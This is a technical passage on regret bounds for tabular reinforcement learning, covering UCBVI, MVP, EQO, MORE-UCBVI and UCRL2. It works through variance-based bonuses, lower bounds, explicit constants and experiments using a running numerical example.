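The leading term in the regret bound is H√(SAK), or 126,000 in the stationary running example. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of Õ(√(H³SAK) + H³S²A) for stage-dependent dynamics. The second term comes from the V* split and is 3.2 million in the example. The first term is larger only after about H³S³A episodes, which is 32 million in the example.

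Variance-based bonuses help model-free learning less. Chen and colleagues report a regret of order √(H⁵SAK) for optimistic Q-learning with Hoeffding bonuses and √(H⁴SAK) with Bernstein bonuses, once K is large. In the example, these rates are 11.3 million and 2.5 million. Q-learning uses a learning rate that favours recent visits, since older ones used outdated values of the next state. The squares of the resulting weights add up to as much as 2H/N, compared with 1/N for equal weights, so the estimate can be as noisy as an average over N/(2H) visits. Model-based learning avoids this problem by applying the current values to all past transitions.

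### Solving for the regret

The law of total variance applies to the true value of the policy the agent plays, V^{π^k}, under the true probabilities P, but the bonus contains the variance of the planned value V^k under P̂. The difference between V^k and V^{π^k} is the gap that the proof bounds, so the regret appears on both sides of the inequality.

For any state-action pair,

Var_P(V^k) ≤ 2·Var_P(V^{π^k}) + 2·P(V^k − V^{π^k})².

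As with the V* split, the squared gaps over all visits add up to at most H²X, apart from noise, where X bounds the total gap over all K episodes at any one step. The variances therefore add up to order KH² + H²X. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives

X ≤ √( SAH·(KH² + H²X) ) ≤ √(H³SAK) + √(H³SA·X).

In the running example this is X ≤ 566,000 + √(320,000·X). Since no agent can lose more than 20 million, we can substitute 20 million for X on the right, which gives a bound of 3.1 million. Substituting 3.1 million gives 1.56 million, and the next two rounds give 1.27 and 1.20 million. The bounds converge to 1.18 million, the largest X that satisfies the inequality.

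For general K, the inequality implies X ≤ 2√(H³SAK) + H³SA. The term containing X on the right side of the original inequality grows only like K^(1/4), so its share of the bound shrinks as K grows. The solution is 2.1 times the leading term at a million episodes and 1.27 times at 100 million.

The variance under P̂ must also be close to the variance under P. Azar and colleagues bound the difference using the L1 distance, which reintroduces a factor of √S. Under stationary dynamics, the resulting error in the sum of variances is of order H²S√(AT), or 36 million in the example. The main term HT is 400 million, so the extra √S has little effect here.

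### Keeping the planned value optimistic

A Bernstein bonus can be too small for the optimism proof when V^k varies less than V*. Azar and colleagues make up for the difference with this third term in the bonus:

√( 8·Σ_y P̂(y|s,a)·min{ 100²·H³S²A·L² / N'_{h+1}(y), H² } / N ).

Here N'_{h+1}(y) is the number of times the agent has reached state y at step h + 1. The fraction is an upper bound on the squared error of the planned value at y.

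The proof of this limit assumes that all planned values computed so far have been optimistic. The gaps at y over all past arrivals then satisfy their own regret bound, of order √(H³S²A·N'). Planned values never rise from one episode to the next, so the current error at y is at most the average past error, which is at most the regret bound divided by N'. This limit ensures that the third term covers any shortfall in the variance, so the next planned value is also optimistic, as the main regret bound requires.

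The constants in the third term are so large that, in the stationary running example with L = 26.7, the fraction falls below H² only after the agent has reached y about 57 billion times at the same step. Over a million episodes, the third term is therefore always √8·H/√N, or 57/√N. For a next value with standard deviation 2.7, as in the two-state example, the variance part is 40/√N. Their sum, 97/√N, is larger than the Hoeffding bonus of 72/√N.

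The bonus in MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) needs no third term. As in the formula of Chen and colleagues above, a large enough 1/N term replaces it, and c_1 ≥ 4 and c_2 ≥ c_1² are enough. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* credits this bonus with avoiding large lower-order terms.

Suppose a state-action pair has 10,000 visits, L is 50, and the next state has value 10, except for a state x that occurs 1% of the time and has value 0. The average next value is 9.9 and the variance part of the bonus is 0.28, for a total of 10.18. If the planned value of x rises to 10, the average rises to 10 and the variance part becomes 0, so the total falls by 0.18. The induction requires that the total never fall when a planned value rises. The proof therefore uses the larger of the variance part and the 1/N part as the bonus. Here the 1/N part is larger, at 16·20·50/10,000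 = 1.6, so the total rises from 11.5 to 11.6.

### The matching lower bound

In the hard problem that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues use to prove that √(H³SAK) is the best possible rate, one of about HSA choices is slightly better than the rest. We can think of each choice as leading either to a state that gives reward until the end of the episode or to one that gives none. The probability of reaching the rewarding state is 1/2 + ε for the best choice and 1/2 for the others.

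To distinguish a success rate of 1/2 + ε from 1/2, the agent needs about 1/ε² trials of each choice, or HSA/ε² episodes in total. If ε is about √(HSA/K), the agent cannot reliably identify the best choice within K episodes, so it loses about εH reward per episode, or H√(HSAK) = √(H³SAK) in total. In the running example, ε is about 0.028, so the agent must distinguish a success rate of 52.8% from 50% among 800 choices. The total reward is either zero or of order H with nearly even odds, so its variance is of order H², the largest possible.

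Chen and colleagues reach the same bound with a problem that spreads the variance over all the steps. A state gives reward 1 per step, and the agent leaves it permanently with probability about 1/H at each step. One of the A actions, which can differ from step to step, lowers this probability by order ε₀/H². Each wrong action reduces the expected total reward by about ε₀/H, so choosing wrongly at every step loses about ε₀. These differences are so small that finding the best actions takes order AH³/ε₀² episodes, which gives regret of order √(H³AK). Using S/2 separate copies of this problem adds the factor S.

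The one-step variance in this problem is of order H at every step, so the variances sum to order H² over the H steps. Because the variances are about equal, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is nearly tight.

The lower bound establishes only the rate at which regret grows. With the constants in Chen and colleagues' proof, it guarantees only that regret is at least about 69 in the running example.

Chen and colleagues also compare learning by exploration with learning from a simulator. Once K is large, UCBVI and an agent with a simulator need the same order of observations to find a policy within ε of optimal.

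### The case for posterior sampling

In *Why Is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy argue that optimistic algorithms are too optimistic over long horizons. These algorithms set a separate confidence bound for each state-action pair, then plan as if every pair were at its most favourable bound at once. Independent errors rarely all have the same sign. If the errors at 20 steps are independent with standard deviation 1, their sum has standard deviation √20, or about 4.5, while adding the one-standard-deviation bounds for each step gives 20.

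Posterior sampling avoids the separate bounds. The agent keeps a probability distribution over models. Before each episode, it draws one model at random and plays the best policy for that model. The random errors in the drawn model partly cancel along a path, as the estimation errors in the learned model do.

The two-state example shows how much of the objection variance-based bonuses answer. Suppose an agent with no choices has observed K episodes and estimates a separate staying probability for each step. The value under its learned model is then exactly the average total reward of those episodes. By the law of total variance, the standard deviation of this estimate is √49/√K, or 7.0/√K.

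| Measure of the error over 20 steps | Size |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the learned model's value | 7.0/√K |
| Sum of the one-step standard deviations, weighted by the chance of reaching each step | 26.6/√K |
| The same sum with the largest possible standard deviation, 10, at each step | 158/√K |

Variance-based bonuses without their logarithms correspond to the second row, and Hoeffding bonuses roughly to the third. Using variances removes most of the excess but leaves a factor of 3.8, close to the maximum of √20. Azar and colleagues write that the estimation errors concentrate "as if they were independent". This is true in the sense that the sum of the bonuses grows like √H·H, as the sum of independent errors of size H would. But the actual errors of a fixed policy are independent and smaller than H, so their sum is only of order H.

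The remaining factor √H is necessary in some problems, since the regret matches the lower bound. Unlike the agent without choices, an optimizing agent picks the action that looks best at each step, which favours actions whose estimates have positive errors. If four actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 1.03 standard deviations on average. Over 20 steps these errors add up to about 20.6 standard deviations, compared with a typical 4.5 for a fixed policy. In Chen and colleagues' hard problem, the losses from wrong actions at different steps add up in the same way.

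The objection therefore applies to problems in which few actions are close to the best, and does not show that optimism has a worse rate in the worst case. According to Azar and colleagues, the earlier guarantees for posterior sampling cover only Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the agent's prior distribution. The bounds for UCBVI hold for every problem of the given size.

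### Problems with little variance

The worst case requires total rewards that vary by order H from one episode to the next. If the total reward lies between 0 and H and has mean v, its variance is at most v(H − v), which is small when even the best policy earns little or when a policy earns close to the maximum. Replacing H² with this variance in the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a smaller regret bound.

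*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* proves such bounds for a version of MVP, which does not need to know in advance how favourable the problem is. The bounds depend on the optimal value v* averaged over starting states, on the expected cost c* of the best policy when the agent minimizes costs, and on a variance var. Here var is the smaller of two maxima over all policies, one of the variance of the total reward and the other of the expected sum of one-step variances of V*, plus those of the rewards if they are random. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

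| Problem | Rate | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | √(H³SAK) | 566,000 |
| Optimal value v* = 1 | √(H²SAK·v*) | 126,000 |
| Optimal cost c* = 1 | √(H²SAK·c*) + H²SA | 142,000 |
| Variance var = 49 | √(HSAK·var) + H²SA | 214,000 |
| Deterministic transitions and rewards | H²SA | 16,000 |

The value and cost bounds do not imply each other. If each of 20 steps can incur a cost of 1 and the best policy avoids it in 19 of them on average, then c* = 1 and the cost bound is small. When the same problem is stated in rewards, v* = 19 and the value bound is 551,000.

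The remainder H²SA comes from trying each of the 800 triples once, which loses up to 20 each time. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this loss on deterministic problems, because the agent has to visit about half the triples to find a good policy. To show that the value bound is also optimal, the paper constructs a problem in which each episode enters a hard subproblem with probability p and otherwise earns no reward. The agent then has only about pK useful episodes, and its regret is of order √(H³SA·pK).

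Zanette and Brunskill obtained an earlier bound of this kind in 2019 with their algorithm EULER. Its leading term is √(Q*SAT) for stationary dynamics, where Q* is the largest one-step variance of the optimal value and the reward at any state-action pair. For stage-dependent dynamics, this becomes √(H²SAK·Q*). In the two-state example, Q* is 7.4, the variance at step 1, and H·Q* is 147, three times the actual total variance of 49. With S, A and K from the running example, EULER's rate would be about 343,000, compared with 198,000 for the leading term based on total variance. EULER's rate is larger because it uses the maximum one-step variance for every step, while the law of total variance bounds the sum of the one-step variances.

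The law also helps when rewards are rare. If the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1, its variance is at most 1 however long the episode is. With stationary dynamics, the leading rate is then √(SAK), with no factor of H. Chen and colleagues describe the search for bounds that barely grow with the horizon as a separate line of research. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, the 2026 paper on stationary dynamics, is part of this research.

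### Problems with clear gaps between actions

Regret can grow much more slowly than √K if the best action is clearly better than the others. The gap of an action is

Δ_h(s,a) = V*_h(s) − Q*_h(s,a),

the loss from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a policy in one episode is the expected sum of the gaps along its path. In the machine example, running a working machine at step 2 has a gap of 0.1, and running a broken one has a gap of 1. An agent that always runs the machine reaches each situation with probability 0.5, so it loses 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, the difference found in the first section.

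In a problem with one decision, an optimistic agent stops taking an inferior action once the bonus falls below the gap Δ. If the variance is σ², this takes order σ²·log K/Δ² visits. The agent loses Δ on each visit, so its total loss is of order σ²·log K/Δ. The agent that knew steps 2 and 3 of the machine example and used Hoeffding bonuses lost at most about 890 in a million episodes. For 100 million episodes, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1,100, whereas a bound proportional to √K would grow tenfold.

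With many steps, an action can look good only because the planned values after it are too high. The agent must then visit later states, including those where it already takes the best action, before it can rule the earlier action out. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) accounts for this in a bound for MVP of order

( Σ_{Δ>0} W/Δ_h(s,a) + Σ_{Δ=0} W/Δ_min + H⁴SA·max(S,H) ) · log K,

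leaving out some logarithmic factors. The sums run over the triples with positive and zero gaps, and Δ_min is the smallest positive gap. W is the smaller of H² and the largest total variance that any policy can face from some state onward, given that it reaches that state.

The paper also proves a lower bound of order Σ_{Δ>0} W/Δ_h(s,a) · log K, which holds even if the variance of whole episodes is close to zero. A rarely reached state with very uncertain outcomes hardly affects the variance of a typical episode, but the agent still has to learn what to do there.

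The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than √(H³SAK) only after many episodes. Suppose all positive gaps in the running example are 1 and W is H² = 400. The two sums then come to 320,000·log K, which falls below √(H³SAK) after about 110 million episodes. The last term adds 128 million·log K, so the full bound falls below √(H³SAK) only after about 50 trillion episodes.

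## Logarithms, constants and measured regret

The Õ notation leaves out constants and logarithms. In the running example, these are so large that at a million episodes every explicit bound is above the trivial limit HK, which is 20 million.

### The explicit bounds in the running example

Drago and colleagues tightened the constants for Bernstein bonuses as well as for Hoeffding bonuses. Under stationary dynamics, their version of UCBVI has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

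Regret(K) ≤ 24e·L·√(HSAT) + 616e·H²S²A·L² + 4e·√(H²TL), with L = ln(5HSAT/δ).

With δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, L is 29.7. The rate √(HSAT) is 126,000, and multiplying it by 24e·L gives 245 million. The remainder is much larger. H²S²A is only 160,000, but it is multiplied by 616e·L², which is about 1.5 million, so the term comes to 236 billion.

The bound drops below the trivial limit only after about 24 billion episodes, and at that point the remainder still makes up 89% of the bound. The Hoeffding version has the same remainder, but with the constant (8/3)e instead of 616e, and it drops below the limit after 940 million episodes. Although its rate is √20 times worse, it stays the lower of the two bounds until about 2.9 trillion episodes.

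One version of MVP follows a doubling rule, which means that it updates its model only when a visit count has doubled. If one ignores logarithms, its regret bound has the optimal rate from the first episode onward. The theorem in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* gives

√( H³SAK · ln⁵(SAHK/δ) ),

up to a constant that it does not state. Without the logarithm, this falls below HK after SAH = 800 episodes. With the logarithm, and with the unknown constant set to 1, it does so after 800·ln⁵(SAHK/δ) episodes. The logarithm is then about 36, its fifth power is 59 million, and the crossing comes at 48 billion episodes.

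| Bound | Dynamics | Rate alone, K = 1 million | Full bound, K = 1 million | Episodes until it falls below HK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | stationary | 566,000 | 1.5 billion | 940 million |
| UCBVI, Bernstein bonus | stationary | 126,000 | 237 billion | 24 billion |
| MVP, constant set to 1 | stage-dependent | 566,000 | 1.8 billion | 48 billion |

A lower-order term can also contain high powers of S and A. The regret bound in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* has a remainder of order S⁸A³·log²(SAK/δ) when rewards total at most 1 per episode. The remainder does not grow with H, but S⁸A³ is 6.4 billion for ten states and four actions. With a constant of 1, the bound exceeds K, the maximum possible regret, until about 9 trillion episodes.

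A bound with large constants can still be useful. *Quantile of Means* (2026) replaces the bonus with a quantile taken over estimates from many batches of data. For bandits, its bound is √(76·K·Σσ²·ln(6KA/δ)) + 469·A·ln(2KA/δ), where the sum is over the variances of the inferior actions. With four actions, variances of 1/4, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 73,500, well below the trivial limit of a million. The second term contains neither S² nor H² because a bandit has no next states to estimate.

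### Regret in small experiments

An algorithm can perform well even when its regret bound is vacuous, because the bound covers the worst problem of the given size and includes the slack from every loose step in the proof. Drago and colleagues therefore ran the algorithms on random problems with three states, three actions and H = 5 or 10, averaging ten runs of 100,000 or a million episodes. UCBVI with Bernstein bonuses did much better than MVP and than UCBVI with Hoeffding bonuses. The regret of those two only began to flatten at a million episodes.

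This is weaker evidence for variance-based bonuses than it looks. In these problems, the third term of the Bernstein bonus would drop below its cap only after hundreds of millions of arrivals at a next state, so it stayed at 2H/√N (or √8·H/√N in the original version) throughout. The test used the original Hoeffding bonus, 7HL/√N, which is more than ten times as large as either Bernstein bonus once a state-action pair has a thousand visits. Much of the difference in regret must come from the factor of 7 and from L, which is outside the square root.

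The second test was RiverSwim, a standard benchmark for exploration. The agent swims against a current along a chain of states, with the large reward at the upstream end, and can always turn back. With five states and H = 10, the best action in the starting state was better than the other by only about 0.1. Over four runs, both Bernstein versions of UCBVI had clearly sublinear regret, while MVP's regret had not begun to flatten by the end.

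The tighter Bernstein bonus cut measured regret by a factor of 1.87, although the leading term of the bound improved by a factor of only 5/4. The size of the bonus explains the measured reduction better. The main parts of the new bonus are smaller by a factor of √2, and the number of visits an agent needs before it drops an inferior action grows with the square of the bonus. The agent would therefore make about half as many visits to inferior actions, which would roughly halve its regret.

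Tests like these can show which constants matter and which algorithms fail to start learning in a realistic number of episodes. They cannot measure how regret grows with S or H, because they cover only three to five states and two horizons. They also cannot confirm a worst-case guarantee, because random problems with three states are far from the worst case.

### Why a fixed logarithm survives to the end

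Even with all constants equal to 1, the bounds have logarithms in front of the optimal rate. The good event has to cover every visit count, so the bonus contains a logarithm ℓ, of order ln(K/δ), that is the same at the first visit and at the last:

b ≈ √( Var·ℓ / N ).

The proof factors √ℓ out of the sum of the bonuses, then uses the pigeonhole argument and the law of total variance to bound the rest by √(H³SAK). The factor √ℓ therefore remains in the regret bound. In *Closing the Log Gap*, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) argue that a better proof would not remove it, because the bonus itself is too large. They cite lower bounds for UCB, the bandit algorithm on which UCBVI is based, which show that the same fixed logarithm increases UCB's regret.

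They also list how much of the logarithm remains in each algorithm's expected regret. The last column gives the resulting factor at a million episodes (ln K = 13.8), with constants set to 1.

| Algorithm | Extra factor under the root | Multiplies the rate by |
|---|---|---|
| EULER | log⁶K | 2,600 |
| MVP with the doubling rule | log⁵K | 710 |
| UCBVI, original MVP | log²K | 14 |
| EQO | log(HSA)·log K | 10 |
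| MORE-UCBVI | none | 1 |

### A logarithm that shrinks with visits and variance

MORE-UCBVI is the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues. It plans like UCBVI, and the main part of its bonus is

√( 64·v/N · max{1, ln(B/(N·v))} ), with B = HK/(SA).

Here v is a cautious estimate of the variance of the next state's value, and it is never below 1. Dividing by N inside the logarithm comes from MOSS, a 2009 bandit algorithm.

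In the running example B is 500,000. For v = 5, the average one-step variance in the worst case, the logarithm is 6.9 after 100 visits and 2.3 after 10,000, and the maximum keeps it at 1 from about 37,000 visits on. A fixed logarithm would be about 26 throughout. One-step variances are typically of order H, so this choice of B makes B/v of order K/(SA), the average number of visits per triple. The logarithm has therefore fallen to a small constant by the time a triple has had about that many visits.

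For one triple with N visits, the sum of √(v/n·max{1, ln(B/(nv))}) over n is at most 6√B + vN/√B. Comparison with an integral shows that the terms up to n = B/v sum to at most 6√B, whatever v is. After that the maximum is 1, and each term is at most v/√B. With B = 500,000 and the 6 left out, the first part adds up over 800 triples to 800·√500,000 = 566,000. The variances over all visits sum to order KH², here 400 million, so the second part is of order 400 million/√500,000, also 566,000. Both equal √(H³SAK), without a logarithm.

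The v inside the logarithm is necessary for this calculation. Without it, the first part would grow to H²SA·√B, or 11.3 million.

With the smaller bonus, the planned value V^k can fall below V*. UCBVI avoids this by requiring every confidence bound to hold at once, and this requirement introduces the fixed logarithm. Zamir and colleagues instead bound the average shortfall in two steps.

1. For one fixed triple, the expected amount by which half the bonus fails to cover the error (P − P̂)V* is of order Var/√B. The other half of the bonus covers the difference between P̂ and P when the proof passes from one step to the next.
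2. A shortfall at step h + 1 passes to step h multiplied by at most 1 + 1/(4H). Over a whole episode the factor stays below 2, for the same reason that (1 + 1/H)^H stays below e.

The remaining term is a sum of expected shortfalls along the path of the optimal policy in the real environment. The weights in this sum do not depend on the data, and expectations add up whether or not the errors are independent, so the proof needs no union bound over triples. By the law of total variance, the sum is of order H²/√B, which in the running example is 0.57 per episode, or 566,000 over a million episodes. The regret from planned values that are too low is therefore of the same order as the regret from values that are too high.

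The result is a bound on expected regret under stage-dependent dynamics:

E[Regret(K)] ≤ O( √(H³SAK) + H³S²A·(log K)² ).

It is the first to match the lower bound up to a constant once K is large. In the running example, with a constant of 1, the second term is about 610 million and exceeds the first term until about 30 trillion episodes.

The algorithm as stated would learn nothing in the running example. Its bonus is never smaller than 4096·H²S·ln(10HS²AK⁴)/N, which stays above 20 until a triple has 55 million visits. No triple can have more than a million, so every action would keep the highest possible planned value throughout. Zamir and colleagues did not optimize these constants and expect that they could be much smaller. They leave stationary dynamics and a smaller remainder for later work.

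They report that they formulated the problem and came up with most of the proof ideas themselves, and that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra helped them remove two logarithmic factors. Placing the variance inside the logarithm removed a factor of log H, and the lemma that controls how shortfalls spread removed a factor of log S. The models also checked proofs and helped with the literature review and the writing.

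### Quasi-optimism

EQO, an earlier algorithm from *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (Lee and Oh, 2025), also gives up strict optimism, but does so to avoid empirical variances in the bonus. It plans like UCBVI with the bonus c/N, where c is the same for all state-action pairs.

A bonus that shrinks like 1/N seems too small, since estimation errors shrink like 1/√N. The proof splits the error so that the bonus has to cover only part of it. For any λ between 0 and 1, on the good event,

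|(P̂ − P)V*| ≤ (λ/4H)·Var(V*) + 3H·ℓ/(λN).

The bonus covers only the second part. The first parts add up to order λH over an episode, by a version of the law of total variance. Lee and Oh prove that V^k + (3/2)·λH is at least V*, and call this property quasi-optimism.

The choice of λ balances regret from underestimation against regret from exploration. Underestimation adds regret of order at most λH per episode, or λHK in total. Exploration adds regret of order HSA/λ, because c is of order H/λ and the sum of 1/N over all visits is of order SA under stationary dynamics. The two terms are equal at λ = √(SA/K), which gives regret of order H√(SAK), the optimal rate for stationary dynamics.

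The theorem includes constants:

Regret(K) ≤ 38H·√(SAK·ℓ₁ℓ₂) + 256HS²A·ℓ₃(1 + ℓ₂).

In the running example with δ = 0.01, the three logarithms are 14.5, 13.1 and 21.0, and c is about 4,650. The bonus falls below H after 233 visits, compared with about 3,500 for the Hoeffding bonus of Drago and colleagues. The regret bound is 670 million at a million episodes and drops below HK after about 73 million episodes, about a thirteenth as many as for the Hoeffding bound. At a million episodes λ is still 0.44, so the proof allows planned values to be too low by up to 13 out of 20. At 100 million episodes, they can be too low by at most 1.5.

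The analysis of EQO also allows individual rewards above 1. It requires only that optimal values and individual rewards lie between 0 and H, so the total reward in some episodes may exceed H.

### EQO in experiments

Lee and Oh compared EQO with UCRL2, UCBVI, EULER, MVP and ORLC, an optimistic algorithm that keeps both upper and lower estimates of the optimal value. They used RiverSwim chains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 states, with horizons of four times the number of states. They ran each algorithm ten times for 100,000 episodes, using the bonus from its theoretical analysis. In a middle state, an attempt to swim upstream succeeds with probability 0.35 and moves the agent backward with probability 0.05. The reward per step is 0.005 at the downstream end and 1 at the upstream end.

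EQO had the lowest regret. ORLC came close on short chains but fell behind on longer ones. With 40 states and H = 160, only EQO reached sublinear regret within the 100,000 episodes. EQO ran for about as long as MVP (6,713 seconds against 6,687) and less than a third as long as UCRL2.

The theorem does not explain this success, because its bound for the 40-state chain is more than 2,000 times the trivial limit of 16 million, whatever δ is. The likelier explanation is that the c/N bonus is smaller than its competitors' bonuses once a state-action pair has many visits.

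The other tests were less one-sided. All the algorithms improved markedly when they used the fact that each reward is at most 1, and EQO stayed ahead. In a deterministic problem where only the last action gives a reward, ORLC beat EQO over 500,000 episodes. A tuned EQO beat both, but Lee and Oh did not tune the other algorithms and concede that the comparison may be unfair. They argue that EQO's single parameter is a practical advantage, since ORLC's bonuses contain at least twenty terms.

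Lee and Oh tuned every algorithm on two larger problems, simplified versions of the Atari game Freeway (198 states) and of a key-and-door puzzle (169 states), for 5,000 episodes. These runs also included posterior sampling, and EQO was competitive but did not stand out. They chose these two problems because most others from the same collections were either too large for tabular algorithms or so simple that greedy planning did best.

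### Expected regret and high-probability regret

The bound for MORE-UCBVI limits expected regret, while the bounds for UCBVI, MVP and EQO limit regret with probability at least 1 − δ. Converting either kind into the other loosens the bound.

A high-probability regret bound fails with probability at most δ, and in those runs the proof guarantees only that regret is at most HK. Failed runs can therefore add up to δHK to expected regret. With δ = 0.01, this is 200,000 in the running example and grows linearly in K. Setting δ = 1/K reduces it to H = 20 but puts another ln K into the bonus at every visit.

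Conversely, by Markov's inequality, at most one run in a hundred has regret above a hundred times the average. If the expected regret is 566,000, that threshold is 56.6 million, which is more than the trivial limit.

Running the algorithm several times works better when the aim is one good policy. Zamir and colleagues pick a random policy from each run, test them all and keep the best. Each run succeeds with at least constant probability, so order ln(1/δ) runs are enough. When the error ε is very small (below about 0.0017 out of a possible 20 in the running example), this takes order H³SA·ln(2/δ)/ε² episodes in total, which matches the lower bound.

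Average regret can also hide rare runs with very high regret. Fan and Glynn showed that, for bandit algorithms tuned to minimize long-run expected regret, the probability of regret above x falls no faster than 1/x. The experiments above would probably miss such runs, because an event that happens in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten runs and a 96% chance of not appearing in four.

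*Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) bounds the probability that regret exceeds any given level, for a UCBVI-type algorithm on problems where the best action is better than the others by a fixed gap. The algorithm replaces the logarithm in the bonus with μK^α, with parameters μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1.

Above a base level, the probability of a regret above x then falls like exp(−x²/(H³K)), as for a normal distribution. This holds until x is of order H^(3/2)·K^((1+α)/2), after which the bound levels off at about exp(−K^α). If the bonus uses the current episode number instead of K, the bound keeps falling like exp(−(x/H)^α). A larger α makes very large regret rarer, but the expected regret grows like K^α instead of the log K that a logarithmic bonus would give.

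In the theorem, the base level is 128H³SA·(0.35·S + μK^α)/gap, which is 41 billion in the running example for α = 1/2, μ = 1 and a gap of 1. The proof sketch has 32H⁶SA in place of 128H³SA, which makes the base level 2,000 times larger for H = 20. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Unified Framework of Distributional Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, also cite H⁶ and call the bound loose.

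Their own algorithm, EQO+, uses the smaller of two bonuses, c₁/N and c₂/√N. It does not take δ as an input, and its guarantee holds for every δ at once. Such a guarantee gives a bound on expected regret without introducing ln K. If the regret exceeds a + b·ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ, for every δ, then its average is at most a + b, because ln(1/δ) averages 1 over δ between 0 and 1.

The bandit version shows how c₁ trades the average against the tail. With only the first bonus, the regret over T rounds is at most

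σ²T·ln(4/δ)/c₁ + (3/2)·c₁A,

apart from one round's loss for each action, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. For four actions, a million rounds and σ = 1/2, this gives:

| c₁ | Bound on expected regret | Bound that fails in at most 1% of runs | Bound that fails in at most one run in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3,900 | 7,500 | 16,700 |
| 500 | 4,200 | 6,000 | 10,600 |

Doubling the bonus raises the bound on expected regret by 8% and lowers the bound for δ = 10⁻⁶ by 37%. With c₁ = σ√(T/A), as in the first row, the expected regret is of order √(AT), with no logarithm. The bound for a given δ is of order √(AT)·ln(1/δ). Lattimore and Szepesvári had conjectured in their textbook on bandits that this rate was attainable.

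With many steps, EQO+ keeps a factor of about √(log K) in its worst-case expected regret. Using both bonuses gives the optimal √K rate and, on problems with clear gaps, regret that grows like log K. But the tail bound on regret is weaker, growing like a power of 1/δ instead of the ln(1/δ) that the first bonus gives alone.

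## Tasks that never reset

In an episodic task the agent returns to a starting state after H steps, so a single mistake can reduce the total reward by at most H. Many tasks, such as keeping a machine running for years, have no reset. The agent acts for one sequence of T steps, and a bad action can affect everything that follows. The dynamics and rewards in this setting are stationary.

### Average reward, bias and diameter

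The benchmark is the optimal average reward ρ*, the highest long-run reward per step that any policy attains. The regret is

Regret(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( ρ* − r_t ),

where r_t is the reward the agent received at step t. Unlike episodic regret, this sum includes luck, and a lucky run can make it negative.

Suppose the machine from the first section never resets. An agent that runs it when it works and services it when it is broken finds it working in two thirds of all steps, so the agent's average reward is 2/3 per step. Always servicing the machine earns an average of 0.6 per step. The first policy is optimal, so the regret of an agent that always services grows by 0.067 per step.

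The total future reward is now infinite, so the bias function h* takes the place of V*. It measures how much more or less reward the agent collects in total because it starts in one state and not another, and it satisfies

h*(s) + ρ* = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · h*(s') ].

Only differences in h* matter, since adding the same constant to h* in every state changes nothing. Servicing a broken machine takes one step, during which the agent would otherwise earn 2/3 on average, so h*(working) − h*(broken) = 2/3. The span of h*, its highest value minus its lowest, is the most the agent can lose by landing in one state instead of another, so it has the same role as H in episodic tasks.

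*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) uses a different quantity, the diameter D. Each pair of states has a policy that gets from the first to the second fastest, and D is the largest expected number of steps that any of these policies takes. The machine has D = 2, because breaking a working machine takes two runs on average. The span is never larger than D, since an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way.

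The span can be much smaller than D. Suppose each service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scratching the machine's paint, and a scratched machine works just as well. Being scratched is a new state that takes about 10,000 steps to reach, so D is about 10,000, while the span is still 2/3.

Some limit on D or the span is necessary. If an untried action might lead to a bad state with no way back, an agent that tries it can lose reward at every later step, and an agent that never tries it may miss a better state forever. Problems with finite D are called "communicating". "Weakly communicating" problems may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. Such states make D infinite, but the span is still finite.

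### UCRL2

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, works in phases, which they call episodes even though nothing resets. When a phase begins at step t, the agent does the following:

1. It computes P̂ and the average observed rewards from all its data, and forms the set of plausible models. The L1 distance between a plausible model and P̂ is at most √(14·S·ln(2At/δ)/N) at each state-action pair, where N is the pair's visit count. The rewards have their own confidence intervals.
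2. It finds the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest average reward.
3. It follows this policy until it has visited some state-action pair as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together.

Extended value iteration carries out the second step. It treats the choice of a plausible model as part of the action, so that the agent in effect also chooses where each action leads. Starting from u_0 = 0, it repeats

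u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s,a) + max over plausible p of Σ_s' p(s')·u_i(s') ],

where r̃ is the highest plausible reward. As in episodic planning with an L1 set, the inner maximum shifts probability from the worst next states to the best one. Once u_{i+1} − u_i is almost the same at every state, that common increase is close to the highest plausible average reward, ρ̃, and u_i serves as the bias function h̃ of the optimistic model.

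If the agent knows everything about the machine except the breakdown probability, and plausible values range from 0.4 to 0.6, extended value iteration picks 0.4. The average reward in that model is 1/1.4 = 0.714, compared with 0.667 under the true probability of 0.5. The gap of 0.048 is the fraction of time the agent runs the machine (2/3), times the error in the probability (0.1), times the difference in h̃ between a working and a broken machine (0.714). This is the simulation lemma for average rewards.

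### How UCRL2's regret adds up

On the good event the true model is plausible, so ρ̃ is at least ρ*, apart from a small planning error. The optimistic planner could also use the best routes of the true model, so the span of h̃ is at most D. Taking rewards as known, the loss at step t is then at most

ρ̃ − r_t = (P̃ − P)h̃(s_t,a_t) + [ Ph̃(s_t,a_t) − h̃(s_{t+1}) ] + [ h̃(s_{t+1}) − h̃(s_t) ],

where P̃ is the optimistic model.

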